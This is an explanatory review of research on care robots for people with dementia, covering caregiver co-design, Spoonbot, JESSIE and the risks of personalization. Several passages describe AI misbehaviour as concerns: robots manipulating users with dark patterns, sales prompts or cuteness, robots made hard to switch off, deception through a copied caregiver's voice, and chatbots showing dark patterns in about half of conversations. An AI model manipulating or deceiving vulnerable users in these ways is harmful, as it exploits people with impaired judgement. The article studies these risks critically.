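# Laurel Riek on robots for dementia care and the risks of personalization

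## Robots designed with caregivers and clinicians, 2019 to 2021

Laurel Riek is a professor of computer science at the University of California San Diego, where she directs the Healthcare Robotics Lab. UC San Diego's *Faculty Profiles* also list a joint appointment in emergency medicine. Some of the lab's research concerns people with dementia or milder cognitive impairment and the relatives who care for them. Alyssa Kubota, who was at San Francisco State University by 2025, led many of these studies. The lab's robots rely on personalization, which means adapting their behaviour and content over time to one person's abilities, preferences and goals. In 2021 Kubota, Riek and three colleagues published an analysis of how personalization can harm people whose abilities are changing. By then the lab had spent several years asking caregivers and clinicians what such robots should do.

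### Dementia, MCI and the work of care

Dementia is a lasting and usually progressive decline in memory, reasoning and daily functioning, most often caused by Alzheimer's disease. Early on, a person may have trouble with attention or problem solving, and in the late stage they may lose the ability to communicate. *Robots for Joy, Robots for Sorrow* (Moharana, Panduro and colleagues, 2019) describes an uneven course between the two, in which some stages plateau for years and others end suddenly. Many people also grow more confused and agitated as the day goes on, which is called sundowning, so a robot that suits someone in the morning may not suit them by late afternoon.

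Mild cognitive impairment (MCI) is a state between normal ageing and dementia. People with MCI struggle with more complicated daily tasks, such as managing medicines and money. In *JESSIE*, Kubota, Peterson and colleagues (2020) report that MCI affects up to 20 percent of people over 65, and that 10 to 15 percent of those affected develop dementia each year, though not everyone with MCI does. Clinicians place the two conditions on one scale. The Alzheimer's Association's *2025 Alzheimer's Disease Facts and Figures* counts a diagnosis as early if it comes at stage 3 (cognitive impairment with early effects on functioning) or stage 4 (mild dementia). Where a person falls on that scale matters a great deal to a robot designer, because someone with MCI can learn a new habit from a conversation, while someone with late-stage dementia may not follow a sentence.

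Families provide most dementia care. Relatives help with eating, washing and dressing, and with medicines, appointments and bills. According to the Alzheimer's Association's *Facts and Figures* page, nearly 13 million unpaid caregivers in the United States provided more than 19 billion hours of care in 2025, worth over $446 billion. Many of them are old and ill themselves. Caregivers also have to take freedoms away from a husband or a parent, and Moharana and colleagues found that guilt over this was common.

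Person-centred care is the prevailing philosophy of good care. In *Somebody That I Used to Know*, their analysis of risks, Kubota, Pourebadi and colleagues (2021) describe it as building on the abilities, goals and preferences a person still has, whereas other approaches try to replace what the person has lost. Guan, Bouzida and colleagues (2021) give an example from a day care centre in *Taking an (Embodied) Cue From Community Health*. A former accountant there believed she still kept the centre's books. A care worker printed invoices for her, and apologised when the accountant scolded her for going over a fifty-dollar budget. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (2025), a review of deception by such robots, shares this outlook and adds that a person's abilities and preferences can differ from day to day and between situations. In person-centred care, caregivers are also expected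 to respect a person's own decisions, which is hard when, for example, the person decides to stop washing.

### What family caregivers asked for

The 2019 study took six months. Moharana and Panduro, both undergraduates, worked with the postdoctoral researcher Hee Rin Lee and with Riek. They attended seminars on dementia, observed people with dementia and staff at memory care centres, sat in on weekly support groups, and interviewed five social workers who ran or coordinated day care centres. Riek explained the slow start in UC San Diego's *The robots that dementia caregivers want* (2019), saying that in healthcare robotics "one should not walk in with a technology hammer." The team drew 16 themes from this material, including denial, isolation and false hope, and turned them into scenario cards. The cards covered situations such as stopping someone from driving, getting someone to bathe,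 and answering the same question again and again. A clinical psychologist checked that the cards would not distress the people using them.

Thirteen family caregivers then designed robots in one-hour workshops. Eleven were women, ten were spouses, and their average age was 70. Three geriatric nursing students also took part. In groups of two or three, the participants picked a scenario, discussed what they already did in that situation, and built a model robot from foam shapes, adding cards for its functions and ways of communicating. The facilitators told them not to worry about plausibility. The groups designed ten robots.

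Some of these were for pleasures that a couple still shared. Judy (the names are pseudonyms) had danced to a jukebox with her husband since they met, but he could no longer operate theirs when she was out. Her Jukebot would play the songs, show the lyrics and encourage them both to dance. The other main role was to take over whatever wore the caregiver down. Five of the ten robots dealt mainly with repetition; Linda's mother could ask where they were going more than twenty times in a ten-minute car ride. Several caregivers wanted the robot to play the "bad guy", for instance by using a doctor's voice to urge his patient to take pills, or by refusing a wife another popsicle so that her husband did not have to. Nancy's robot, Rosie, was partly for Nancy herself. When it detected that her husband was speaking to her angrily, it would remind her that the anger came from his dementia, not from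 any failing in her care.

The caregivers' firmest advice was never to correct a person with dementia. If a man who is already at home asks to go home, telling him he is already there does not help. It works better to call it a good idea, point out that it is dark outside, and suggest staying for today. Seven years later, caregivers interviewed for *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* (2026) also often noticed that a person was disoriented and deliberately did not intervene, wary of a mistimed correction. One participant thought a robot should know whether the person "likes being told or asked". Such a robot is harder to design than an ordinary reminder device, which needs only correct information, because it also needs some way of telling when that information will upset someone.

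Moharana and colleagues also reported a link between the stage of dementia and the role of the robot. They wrote that caregivers wanted a robot for early dementia to stay in the background and help the two people interact, and a robot for later stages to be in the foreground, dealing with the person directly so that the caregiver could rest. The evidence for this is thin. There were only ten foam models, and in the paper's own list of designs, both robots for early dementia count as foreground, while one of the two meant only for later stages is a background monitoring device. Moharana and colleagues also acknowledged that a robot that stands in for the caregiver may displace human contact when the person has little of it left.

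All of these wishes came from caregivers. The team observed people with dementia but did not design with them, and the two groups' interests sometimes conflict. For example, a robot that refuses things relieves the caregiving spouse but restricts the one with dementia. The team set out to include family caregivers because designers had overlooked them, and it did so, but it could not also establish what their relatives with dementia wanted.

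Lee, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Reimagining Robots for Dementia*, returned to the question with both partners taking part. Lee co-authored the 2019 study, but Riek did not co-author this one. The researchers worked with a dementia advocacy organisation and treated each couple as carepartners who support one another. The people with dementia said their main difficulty was stigma, such as the fear that others would consider them abnormal, more than the symptoms themselves. None of the ten foam robots had addressed this. They felt respected when a robot could wait for a slow answer without judging it, a feature that Lee and colleagues call slow communication. Partners also disagreed about what a robot should be like, and Lee and colleagues advise letting them negotiate during the design. *Exploring robot-led activities between people living with dementia and family care partners*, a later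 project that also involved both partners, gives an example of how they can differ. The person with dementia may enjoy a companion robot for its comfort, while the care partner asks whether it is durable and fits the routine.

The objection is serious. The 2019 workshops are still good evidence of what exhausts caregivers, but they are much weaker evidence of what is good for people with dementia.

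### Spoonbot and the limits of speech

Including people with dementia in design becomes harder as the condition advances. Guan and colleagues, Riek among them, pointed out that designers who do work with people with dementia mostly work with those in the early stage, although the need is greater later. To design for the late stage, Guan's team worked for a year and a half with seven social workers and care practitioners from the Alzheimer's Association and adult day care, and built Spoonbot.

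Spoonbot is a tabletop robot shaped like an old radio. Its arm holds a spoon and mimics eating while the radio plays hits from the 1950s. This is meant to encourage someone sitting opposite to copy the movement. Suction cups fix the robot to the table because people with dementia can handle objects roughly.

Movement is used because a spoken prompt requires abilities that dementia can impair. The listener must first understand the words, and abstract language becomes difficult in moderate to advanced dementia. She must then act on an intention, which depends on prospective memory, the memory for things one plans to do. Guan and colleagues note that this may be mostly intact in the early stages, when reminders still help, and that it weakens later. Finally, she must begin the movement. Ava, a social worker with 20 years' experience, said that by this point a reminder "just doesn't mean anything".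 The person can often carry on with a task once moving, but has forgotten how to start. Spoken prompts that people don't understand can also do harm. Some people have anosognosia, meaning the condition itself leaves them unaware of their impairment. A question they cannot follow makes them feel that something is wrong with them, with no explanation for it, and they may become angry.

Procedural memory, which stores practised movements, and the response to rhythm are better preserved. Belinda, who worked in day care, described a woman whom staff usually had to feed. When the woman sat in a group and saw others eating, she picked up a spoon and put it in her mouth. A couple of seconds later she could no longer use it.

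Nobody with dementia tried Spoonbot, because the pandemic had closed the care centres, so that anecdote is about as strong as the study's evidence for the principle gets. The team showed the robot to professionals as a design probe, an object for provoking discussion, and stated that they could not conclude whether the approach supports the agency of people with dementia. Julia, another social worker, thought that even if the robot never got anyone to eat, it might hold a person's attention for a few minutes while the caregiver did something else.

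In their 2021 analysis, Kubota and colleagues describe Spoonbot as using a person's favourite music, but the prototype in Guan and colleagues' paper played popular hits from one decade. The prototype was therefore tailored to a stage of dementia and a generation, but not yet to an individual.

### JESSIE: a clinician lays out the cards

People with MCI can follow speech and say what they want from a session, so a robot for them can talk a good deal. JESSIE (short for "Just Express Specifications, Synthesize, and Interact") lets a clinician program such a robot without writing code. Kubota and colleagues built it in 2020 for Kuri, a small commercial robot with expressive eyes, which they placed on a table so that nobody would trip over it. Kuri was to lead compensatory cognitive training, which teaches strategies, such as taking notes or keeping keys in a fixed place, that reduce the effect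 of impairment on daily life. Robots that support memory, attention or planning in this way are called cognitively assistive robots.

The clinician works with printed cards. Each blue card stands for one of 14 activities, such as a greeting, a number game, a mindfulness exercise, or congratulations. The clinician lays these cards out in the order the robot should perform them. Each orange card stands for an event the robot can sense, such as a touch, and has an arrow pointing to a blue card below it, which is the robot's reaction. An orange card applies throughout the session, wherever it lies on the table. The clinician can also have the robot congratulate someone only if the score in a game passes a threshold.

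Software then reads the marker on each card and translates the layout into linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about how events unfold. It adds to the ordinary "not", "and" and "implies" a few operators for time, among them "next" (○), "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇). One of the paper's examples is a rule to play music if the person is not engaged, which could take this form:

□(¬engaged → ○music)

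This formula means that whenever the person is not engaged, music comes next. A program named slugs takes the whole set of formulas, including assumptions about how the person and the surroundings may behave, and searches for a controller that satisfies them. The controller is a finite set of states with rules for moving between them. Another program, LTLstack, runs the controller. At each time step, LTLstack reads the sensors, checks whether the current activity has finished, finds the next state and starts the matching behaviour on the robot.

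This method, known as control synthesis, produces controllers that are correct by construction. If a controller that meets the specification exists, the software generates one, so a novice has no code to write by hand and get wrong. The guarantee is only that the controller satisfies the formulas, not that the touch sensor works or that the number game helps the person.

Four neuropsychologists, a psychiatry professor and a research coordinator, all of whom worked with MCI patients, tested the system. They had little or no programming experience, and none had programmed a robot. After an introduction, each designed a session for someone they were working with, asking a researcher for help if necessary, and watched Kuri carry it out. They made eight programs, in an average of two minutes and 15 seconds each, and every program ran to completion. They gave JESSIE an average score of 90.83 out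 of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire. The team also ran one clinician's program on a different robot, a TurtleBot 2, which made a sound where Kuri would nod.

These results are encouraging for a first test, but the test had gaps. According to a footnote in the paper, the automatic translation from cards to formulas was not yet complete, so a researcher did that step by hand. The team finished the automatic translation afterwards. The programs used about seven activity cards and fewer than one sensor card on average, so most were close to plain sequences. Control synthesis is most useful for programs with many conditions and reactions, which the clinicians hardly tested. The team also did not compare JESSIE with any other way of programming a robot.

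No one with MCI took part, but the lab included people with MCI in designing its later home robot, CARMEN. Cruz-Sandoval, Murakami and colleagues, including Kubota and Riek, reported in *PODER* (2025) that, to their knowledge, people with MCI and early dementia had not yet taken part in programming robots.

### Who does the personalizing

With JESSIE, a clinician who knows the patient decides what the robot will do, much as therapists have always tailored cognitive training. The clinicians in the test wanted the robot to do more. One suggested that it encourage a person who seemed frustrated. Others imagined it observing quietly at first to learn someone's routines, then taking a more active part as the impairment progressed. A clinician cannot be in the house to rearrange the cards each time something changes, and families rarely have the time or technical confidence to do it. Robots that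 personalize themselves are of interest for this reason, but Kubota and Riek (2021) still called such personalization an open challenge.

In their 2021 analysis, Kubota and colleagues divide personalization into two tasks, preference learning and behaviour adaptation. Preference learning means predicting what a person will like from known preferences, which the system often infers from past behaviour. For example, a robot might note which songs a woman responded well to and choose new ones accordingly. Behaviour adaptation means adjusting what the robot does, usually in response to outside events, whether within seconds or over a long period. The robot might make a noise when her attention wanders, or adopt a more encouraging manner because she does better with it. Engineers commonly use reinforcement learning for behaviour adaptation, in which a system tries actions and comes to favour those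 that earn a reward.

Some evidence suggests that adapting helps. Kubota and colleagues cite an experiment by Adriana Tapus and others in which a robot matched the difficulty of a game to the performance of people with dementia, who then did better at it, engaged more and enjoyed it more. But a clinician who rearranges the cards has decided on the new session and can explain it to the family, whereas a robot that learns makes changes without anyone deciding on them. Most of the learning methods available in 2021 also assumed that a user's abilities and preferences stay constant.

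## The 2021 warning: four ways adaptation can harm

Kubota and colleagues presented *Somebody That I Used to Know* on 25 September 2021 at We Robot, a conference on robotics, law and policy. They named four risks of adapting a robot to someone with dementia: unsafe adaptation, lost autonomy, social isolation and manipulation. They drew on published studies, their lab's design work with caregivers and clinicians, and the record of other personalized technology, such as social media. They had not run a trial of adaptive robots, so some of their claims rest on measurements and others are forecasts.

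Unsafe adaptation happens when a robot misjudges the person. Isolation and manipulation are mostly dangers of accurate personalization, because a robot tailored to someone's preferences is better company and can also sell them things more easily. Better learning algorithms would reduce misjudgements but could make isolation and manipulation worse.

### When the robot misjudges the person

*Enabling Longitudinal Personalized Behavior Adaptation for Cognitively Assistive Robots*, Kubota's 2023 doctoral dissertation, gives the technical background and extends the four risks to people with other cognitive impairments. Reinforcement learning usually treats an interaction as a Markov decision process (S, A, T, R, γ). S is the set of states the robot might face, such as an engaged or a distracted person. A is the set of actions it can take, such as giving a hint. T gives the probability that an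 action in one state leads to another state, R gives the reward, and γ sets how much future rewards count. The robot looks for a policy, or rule for choosing an action in each state, that earns the highest expected reward.

The robot can learn such a policy only if T and R stay fairly stable, so it assumes that a person's abilities and preferences are constant. If a hint helped last month, the robot will give hints this month. But someone whose dementia has progressed may no longer understand the hint, and someone who understood it in the morning may find it upsetting in the evening. The robot also cannot observe a person's state directly. In Kubota's example, a frown might mean frustration with the training or sadness about something else. Some methods estimate the probability of each possible state, but the calculations become unmanageable when the interaction is complex.

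A new robot also faces the cold start problem, meaning that it knows nothing about its user and learns by trying things. A music service does little harm by playing the wrong song, but a robot that makes a loud noise may frighten someone who cannot tolerate it, and it could avoid that mistake only by knowing her tolerance beforehand. Inverse reinforcement learning can reduce the need for blind trials by having the robot watch an expert, such as a therapist, and infer the expert's goal. But the experts here are caregivers and clinicians who are already short of time. They also do not always act optimally, so the robot may learn their bad habits.

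Simpler methods also have trouble with changing abilities. The robot in the Tapus experiment used thresholding, meaning it changed the game's difficulty when a measure of the player's speed and accuracy crossed a set level. How well this works depends partly on how much of the player's past performance the robot considers.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a woman usually scores 80 percent in a memory game and then drops to 40 percent. The robot makes the tasks easier once her average is 60 percent or lower. If it averages her last ten sessions, then after k low scores the average is

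(80 × (10 − k) + 40 × k) / 10 = 80 − 4k

which reaches 60 only when k is 5. She has to struggle through five sessions before the robot changes anything. If it averages only the last two sessions, a single low score is enough, because (80 + 40) / 2 = 60. That is helpful if her abilities really have declined. If she was just tired one evening, the robot makes the game easier for no good reason, and the rule applies again after the next session even if she is back at 80, because the average is still 60. A window of four or five sessions would only split the difference. The score of 40 looks the same whether the cause is a bad evening or a lasting decline, and to tell them apart the robot needs other information, such as the time of day or a daughter's remark that her mother slept badly.

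Kubota and colleagues call a failure to adapt an error of omission and a wrong adaptation an error of commission. In the illustration, the ten-session robot makes an error of omission and the two-session robot makes an error of commission. They warned that either kind could lower a person's confidence in her own mind and contribute to anxiety or depression. A caregiver could watch for such errors, but that would add to the caregiver's work. In *Responsible Personalisation*, a 2026 analysis that Kubota co-authored, Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues consider robots that ask a human to guide or approve changes at key points. They write that this can protect the user's autonomy, but that people's feedback can be contradictory and waiting for it slows the robot down.

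In 2021, Kubota and colleagues cited a study of facial-analysis software that was fairly accurate on older adults without dementia but significantly less accurate on those with it. Caregivers might one day rely on such software to detect pain or agitation. Kubota and colleagues predicted that its errors could lead to missed alarms, or to so many false ones that the caregiver stops responding. They also cited reports linking Paro, a robotic baby seal used in dementia care, with irritability, hallucinations and disinhibition in people with severe dementia, and with overstimulation in groups. Those reports are a reason for caution about robots in general, but they do not show that adaptation caused these effects.

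Other research on Paro is more favourable. Hung, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical considerations in the use of social robots for supporting mental health*, cite a systematic review which found that Paro eased behavioural and psychological symptoms and reduced medication use. They also describe a human misjudgement. Recreation staff in a Canadian care home invited only English speakers to sessions with Paro. Mrs Zhang, an 85-year-old Mandarin speaker, sat alone, smiling as she watched the others. When a researcher invited her to join, she hugged and kissed the robot and told it about her white cat and how much she missed her family. The staff had assumed she would not benefit, though Paro needs almost no language. A biased algorithm could repeat that mistake in many homes at once, but leaving the decision to people does not rule it out.

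### The woman who wanted more than ten popsicles

Kubota and colleagues illustrated lost autonomy with a case from the 2019 caregiver workshops. Kenneth's wife had dementia, cancer and diabetes. After long stomach trouble, popsicles were the only food she enjoyed, and she wanted more than ten a day. Kenneth wanted to stop her but found it hard because the popsicles gave her so much joy.

As Moharana and colleagues describe it, the robot Kenneth imagined would bring popsicles when she asked. It would tell her firmly that this was the last one until tomorrow only after she had had several, and Kenneth could then mildly agree and stay out of the argument. The 2021 retelling also differs in saying that too many popsicles upset her stomach. In the original, the stomach trouble came first, and popsicles were what she could still enjoy. A refusal would be harder on her there, since she has little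 else to look forward to eating.

A robot could always obey her. Kubota and colleagues cite Amanda and Noel Sharkey, who have written on the ethics of robot care for the elderly, for the view that giving users ultimate control should strengthen their sense of autonomy and protect their privacy. But dementia can impair judgement, and an obedient robot would keep fetching popsicles while her blood sugar rose. It also could not step in during an emergency without her approval, for example if she climbed on an unsteady chair to reach a cupboard.

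A robot that refuses would protect her health, but it would overrule a grown woman in her own home and deny her one of her few remaining pleasures. The Sharkeys considered robots that supervise people and restrain them from dangerous acts, and warned of "a slippery slope towards authoritarian robotics." Eating a popsicle is very different from falling off a chair, but a robot with one general rule about preventing harm might treat them alike.

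Kubota and colleagues also discuss a robot that explains why she should not have another popsicle, or else distracts her. They group the two together, but an explanation gives her a reason she can reject, while a distraction works only if she stops thinking about what she wanted. As her dementia advances and she can no longer follow explanations, the robot would probably rely more on distraction. Personalization would make it good at distracting her, because it would know which other treats and topics of conversation she enjoys. Kubota and colleagues acknowledge that skilful redirection still restricts her autonomy. They leave open how the robot should behave, though they expect people would want it to put health and safety first, as people expect of human caregivers.

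They describe what she stands to lose using three terms from research on people with dementia who want to go on living at home. Agent autonomy is the ability to carry out one's decisions. Choice autonomy is the ability to express what one wants. Actual autonomy concerns whether a person's choices reflect her identity, personality and way of life. Kenneth's wife may need someone else to fetch the popsicle, but she can say clearly that she wants it, so her choice autonomy is intact. Only people who know her history can judge whether ten popsicles a day fits the person she has always been. She may have managed her diet strictly for years, or she may always have put pleasure ahead of doctors' orders. A robot that learned only from her behaviour since her diagnosis would have good evidence of what she asks for but very little about how she lived before.

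The caregivers reported a disagreement between a husband and wife. The robot was a foam model, so nobody has seen how she would have responded to a refusal from it. Kubota and colleagues also cite research suggesting that personalized robots can support autonomy. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2025), a review of 248 publications, found the same split. Robots may free older people from relying on others while making them rely on a machine that can break down. Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues map the arguments without weighing them, so their review doesn't show which effect is larger.

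Hung and colleagues describe a case that bears on who should choose a robot's settings. A woman was delighted to play with Paro in a group, but her son found the activity childish and embarrassing. After talking with his siblings, he accepted that she wanted to take part. If a robot had taken its settings from the son at the start, she would have lost an activity she enjoyed for the sake of her dignity. Most residents in the two studies did not report feeling infantilized, although two women in one of them said the robots were for others who were "more needy."

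### Preferring the robot's company

A robot that learned someone's likes and dislikes might come close to a "perfect companion," as Kubota and colleagues put it. It could answer the same question twenty times in a car without losing patience. They worried that a person with dementia might come to choose such a robot over other people, especially if she mistook it for a person. Over-attachment goes further, to a bond strong enough to displace human company or cause distress when the robot is removed. Removal is common because a robot on loan from a research project goes back when the project ends. Kubota and colleagues added that the therapeutic benefit may also be lost when the robot is removed.

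Caregivers may change their behaviour too. Kubota and colleagues reasoned that a family would trust a personalized robot more than a generic one, and so leave the person alone with it for longer. This can happen without anyone intending neglect. An exhausted husband who sees his wife content with the robot has good reason to leave her with it for another hour. A badly fitted robot can also isolate someone. If it keeps asking more than she can manage, she may lose confidence in her ability to communicate and withdraw from friends and family.

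This part of the 2021 paper is largely prediction. For the distress that follows a robot's removal and the loss of human contact, Kubota and colleagues cite a review of argument-based ethics literature, which collects scholars' arguments and doesn't measure how often these harms occur. The problems that make companion robots attractive are better documented. Anxiety, boredom and depression are common among people with dementia in assisted living.

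Hung and colleagues have since reported on studies of robots in Canadian long-term care. Their Paro study had ten participants, all with dementia, half of them in the middle stage and three in the late stage. A year-long study that began in 2023 used Lovot, a wheeled robot that recognises faces, follows people around and responds to hugs. It had 36 participants, with an average age of about 87. Sessions lasted from 5 to 30 minutes, and staff or researchers were always present to help. The researchers reported less loneliness and did not see the robots replace human care during the studies.

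When the Paro project ended, the team left the robot at the care home. When they came back for it, they found that staff had placed it with residents without supervision. Nobody had come to harm, but this is an actual instance of the withdrawal that Kubota and colleagues predicted. Its cause seems more ordinary than the one they proposed. Paro adjusts to how people handle it, but it is far from being tailored to someone's life, and the obvious change was that the researchers had left. If their absence was the cause, staffing may matter more than how well the robot fits the person, and a study with a facilitator in every session will tend to miss the problem.

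Hung and colleagues report four ethical problems: unequal access, consent, substitution and infantilization. The absence of over-attachment is mildly reassuring, but the sessions were short and other people were in the room, so attachment to the robot had little chance to replace other people. The finding would be more reassuring if it came from someone who had lived alone with a robot for a year.

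Comparing robots with human company can also mislead. Leineweber and colleagues quote one work which argues that during a pandemic the alternative to a robot is often no company at all, so robots "afford companionship where it is lacking." This is a good reply to the claim that companion robots always take something away, but a weaker defence of buying robots for an understaffed care home, where residents lack company partly because of budget decisions.

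### Cuteness, sales prompts and the off switch

A dark pattern is a design that leads users to act against their own interest, such as a pre-ticked box on a website. Dementia weakens judgement and communication, so a person may be less able to spot such a trick or tell anyone about it. Kubota and colleagues gave the example of a robot that recommends a sponsor's meal kit and asks for a credit card number, which the user happily supplies. They also warned that a robot might gain access to private accounts, and that a developer could deliberately make the robot hard to switch off or stop using. Families with little technical confidence might not work out how to do either.

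They presented these as possibilities and described dark patterns in robotics as largely unexplored. Their evidence was indirect, drawing on social media companies' use of personal information to keep people engaged and target advertising, and on a study which found that the perceived trustworthiness of a robot's face affects people's intention to buy it. They also took up Cherie Lacey and Catherine Caudwell's argument that cuteness can itself be a dark pattern, since people grow fond of an adorable robot and then tell it more. They named Buddy, a home robot whose marketing asked how anyone could resist its cuteness and not want to adopt it. The Conversation's *Super cute home robots are coming* describes the combination that worries these researchers, in which extremely appealing robots recognise a family's faces and voices, carry cameras, connect to the internet and keep learning from each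 interaction.

There is now better evidence that cuteness affects how people respond to robots. In *The ‘Aww’ Factor*, Perugia, Ankersmit and colleagues (2026) had 156 people rate the cuteness of 251 robots and the emotions each one evoked, and had another 152 people rate how much the robots made them want to take care of them. Cuter robots evoked more positive emotions and a stronger wish to care for them, and the emotions accounted for part of the link between cuteness and caretaking. But these were online surveys of people with an average age of about 34, and they didn't test whether people would give a robot money or tell it a secret. The earlier studies that Perugia and colleagues review had mixed results. Two experiments found that babyish features made robots seem more trustworthy, and another found no difference. In one study, cuteness raised people's initial interest in a robot,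 but long-term acceptance depended on whether they found it useful.

Kubota and colleagues also argued that a physical body makes a robot more persuasive than a screen. Andriella and colleagues find the evidence on trust less consistent. One study found no significant difference in trust between a robot and its virtual counterpart, although people tended to trust the robot more in later sessions. Another found no significant difference between a robot and a smart speaker. In a healthcare study, participants trusted a robot more than a tablet and followed its instructions more. The findings of greater trust are worrying because they apply most closely to care robots, which work in healthcare and stay for a long time. In 2026, Andriella and colleagues still considered the risks of personalization under-explored in robotics, drawing on three workshops and debates among sixteen experts.

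The clearest examples of personalized manipulation so far come from software without a body. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026) counts human-likeness itself as a possible dark pattern and gives as its example Replika, a companion chatbot that adapts to its user. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on defences against manipulative chatbots, cites a benchmark in which researchers found dark patterns in roughly half of conversations across 14 language models. A robot that uses such a model to talk could bring the same dark patterns into someone's home, whether or not its maker intended them.

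Ryan Calo argued more broadly, in a newspaper article about home robots, that the basic problem with any technology in the home is that "someone else designed and controls it." Tech Policy Lab's *Human vulnerability to ‘cuteness’ could open door for robots, Co-Director opines* (2026) summarises the article. On that view, a plain robot with a bad business model is more dangerous than a cute robot with a good one, and regulators should not start with a robot's appearance.

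Kubota and colleagues recommended teaching caregivers about the risks, preferably in person before the robot arrives. This should help with over-attachment, because caregivers can learn the signs and act on them. It may help less with manipulation. According to *AI Watchdog*, people who recognise a manipulative design still report that it influences them, and a person with dementia is less likely to recognise it.

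## Consent, privacy and responsibility when capacity changes

A robot can adapt to a person with dementia only by collecting information about her, and it must keep collecting it as her condition changes. Meanwhile, she may lose the capacity to consent. Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand a particular choice, reason about it and communicate a decision, so it can vary with the decision and the time of day. She may be able to choose her lunch but not to evaluate a data-sharing agreement.

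### What a robot learns about a household

Kubota and colleagues say that people lose privacy when technology is personalized, whether or not they have dementia. Personalized systems gather personal and health information over long periods. Developers often combine it with other data, and other machine-learning systems then use it to predict people's behavior. A robot that leads memory exercises might keep only scores and response times, but even these could reveal a decline that the person has not mentioned to her family, or has not noticed. Robots for reminiscence therapy, which encourages people to recall their past, hold more intimate material. One of them, MARIO, could store personal information from relatives and caregivers, including details the person had not disclosed herself.

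Kubota and colleagues also warn of proxy discrimination, in which a system treats a group worse by using a measure that correlates with membership in the group. An insurer might use software that never receives a dementia diagnosis but still charge more to people who pause for a long time before answering. Someone who let a robot record her response times in a game did not agree to that use of them, and could not have agreed if nobody told her such software existed.

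A husband or daughter may want the data a robot collects more than anyone else does. Kubota and colleagues sort care technology into devices used "by" people with dementia, such as reminders, devices used "with" them, such as telephones, and devices used "on" them, such as fall detectors. One robot can be all three if it runs a memory game, makes video calls and watches for falls, but the person may think of it only as a game. Caregivers already use cameras to check whether someone has fallen or wandered off, and independence and privacy often come second to preventing harm.

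In *Designing user-centered policy for social robotics*, Dosso, Martin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 Canadians with personal or professional experience of ageing and dementia. Privacy came up in every interview. One relative wanted limits so that robots "don't see you in the shower or on the toilet." The conflict between safety and privacy depends partly on the choice of sensor. A sensor on the front door would alert a husband when his wife went out at night, without filming her in bed, but she might still object to anyone tracking when she goes out.

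### Irene's consent, from early to late dementia

Informed consent means understanding what one is agreeing to and choosing it freely. Kubota and colleagues describe three ways to obtain it, drawn from work by Ienca and colleagues on robots in dementia care. A person with enough capacity can consent directly or write an advance directive, which records her wishes for a time when she can no longer decide. A proxy, such as a relative, can also decide for her. Ienca and colleagues suggest that combining the three may better protect her autonomy. Kubota and colleagues add ongoing consent, which means asking for agreement repeatedly during use and treating signs of distress as withdrawal of consent. They found no standard procedure across institutions or countries, and no clear answer on who should give consent.

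Suppose Irene, an invented user, is 72 and has early dementia. She wants a robot to lead memory exercises in her kitchen. She can consent directly, as long as someone explains the recording plainly and checks that she understands. Dosso and colleagues took similar care with their interviewees, two of whom reported living with dementia. They sent consent forms at least a week ahead, telephoned, and asked each person to recall the main points, a method known as teach-back. They went over consent again at the start of the interview. The lab's later study of its home robot CARMEN used a consent quiz. These checks can show that Irene understood what someone told her, but nobody can tell her in advance everything a learning robot will infer.

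Irene also writes a directive. She wants to keep the robot for as long as possible, she allows her son to see her scores, and she does not allow a camera. She makes these decisions herself while she can still weigh them, but she is guessing about a robot that will change with every software update and a stage of dementia she has not reached.

Two years later she has moderate dementia. On a good morning she can say whether she feels like doing the exercises, but she can no longer follow an explanation of where the recordings go, so she can consent to the activity herself but not to the use of her data. Then her son finds her in the street at night and wants the robot to have a camera. Her directive forbids it, but she wrote it before she began to wander. As her proxy, he should decide as she would have decided. He probably knows better than anyone what that would be, but he also has his own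 interest in the camera because it would ease his worry.

By late dementia, Irene rarely speaks, and her son makes all decisions about data. When the robot starts the exercises, she turns her chair away and sometimes cries. She had asked in her directive to keep the robot, but under ongoing consent it should stop. Kubota and colleagues report general agreement that people with dementia may withdraw at any time, in words or by showing distress.

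The opposite conflict, which is harder, would arise if her son did install the camera and Irene now smiled whenever the robot recognised her and greeted her by name. The directive is the only decision about cameras that she made with full understanding, and enjoying a greeting is not the same as agreeing to be filmed. But enforcing the directive would take away something she now enjoys to protect privacy she no longer seems to miss. Combining the three routes does not settle which should prevail. A robot that recognised her without storing or sending any images might come close to respecting both her directive and her present enjoyment, although it would still violate the directive's wording.

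Ongoing consent is also difficult in practice. Kubota and colleagues want the robot to answer questions clearly, with visual aids if necessary, and to communicate in ways that suit the person's stage of dementia, including imitation and music. Gestures and music may be enough to offer an activity, as Spoonbot offers a meal by moving its arm, but they can't explain that a company wants to keep a recording for five years. Behavior is also hard to interpret. Irene may be crying because her hip hurts, and if she sat through the exercises without protest, that might be apathy. A robot that monitored her face for signs of refusal would have to collect more data to learn whether she objected to data collection, using software that tends to be less accurate for people with dementia.

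Kubota and colleagues also suggest that a robot's long record of a person's choices could help clinicians assess the person's competence. This might give a fairer picture than a short appointment on a bad day. But scores from a kitchen memory game could then contribute to Irene losing the right to decide for herself, so she should have the chance to agree to that use separately, while she still can.

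### Going along with a false belief

Ongoing consent cannot cover deception, because asking the person would reveal it. She could agree only in advance, or a proxy could agree for her. Human caregivers often deceive people with dementia, usually to spare them distress. Kubota and colleagues write that the former accountant's care worker respected her expertise by allowing her belief. But the care worker went further than allowing it and acted a part, printing invoices and apologising for overspending.

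Defenders of such lies consider them benign as long as they serve the person's interests, though the deceiver then has to judge what those interests are. Some defenders add that people take real comfort from a robot's simulated sympathy. Opponents call the practice a "moral failure" because it alters someone's perception of reality and may leave her with a different understanding of the world from everyone around her.

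Robots introduce a kind of deception that the accountant did not face. In what researchers call a Turing deception, someone believes that a robot is human and may credit it with motives and feelings. Kubota and colleagues describe how a robot could be given a caregiver's face or voice to coax a person back to bed or persuade her to take her medicine. They call this deception but think it may be desirable in some cases. It seems harder to defend than the invoices, because the accountant already believed that she had the job, and the lie gave her standing among people who knew her and could stop at any time. A copied voice creates a new belief to make someone comply, and it could also be used to sell her something.

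Kubota and colleagues leave open whether robots should lie as caregivers do. They ask that a robot try to prevent confusion and frustration and relieve them when they occur, calling a human if necessary. The robot should also cause no worse confusion or frustration than a person might feel with a human caregiver. A trial could at least test this last standard by comparing robots with human caregivers.

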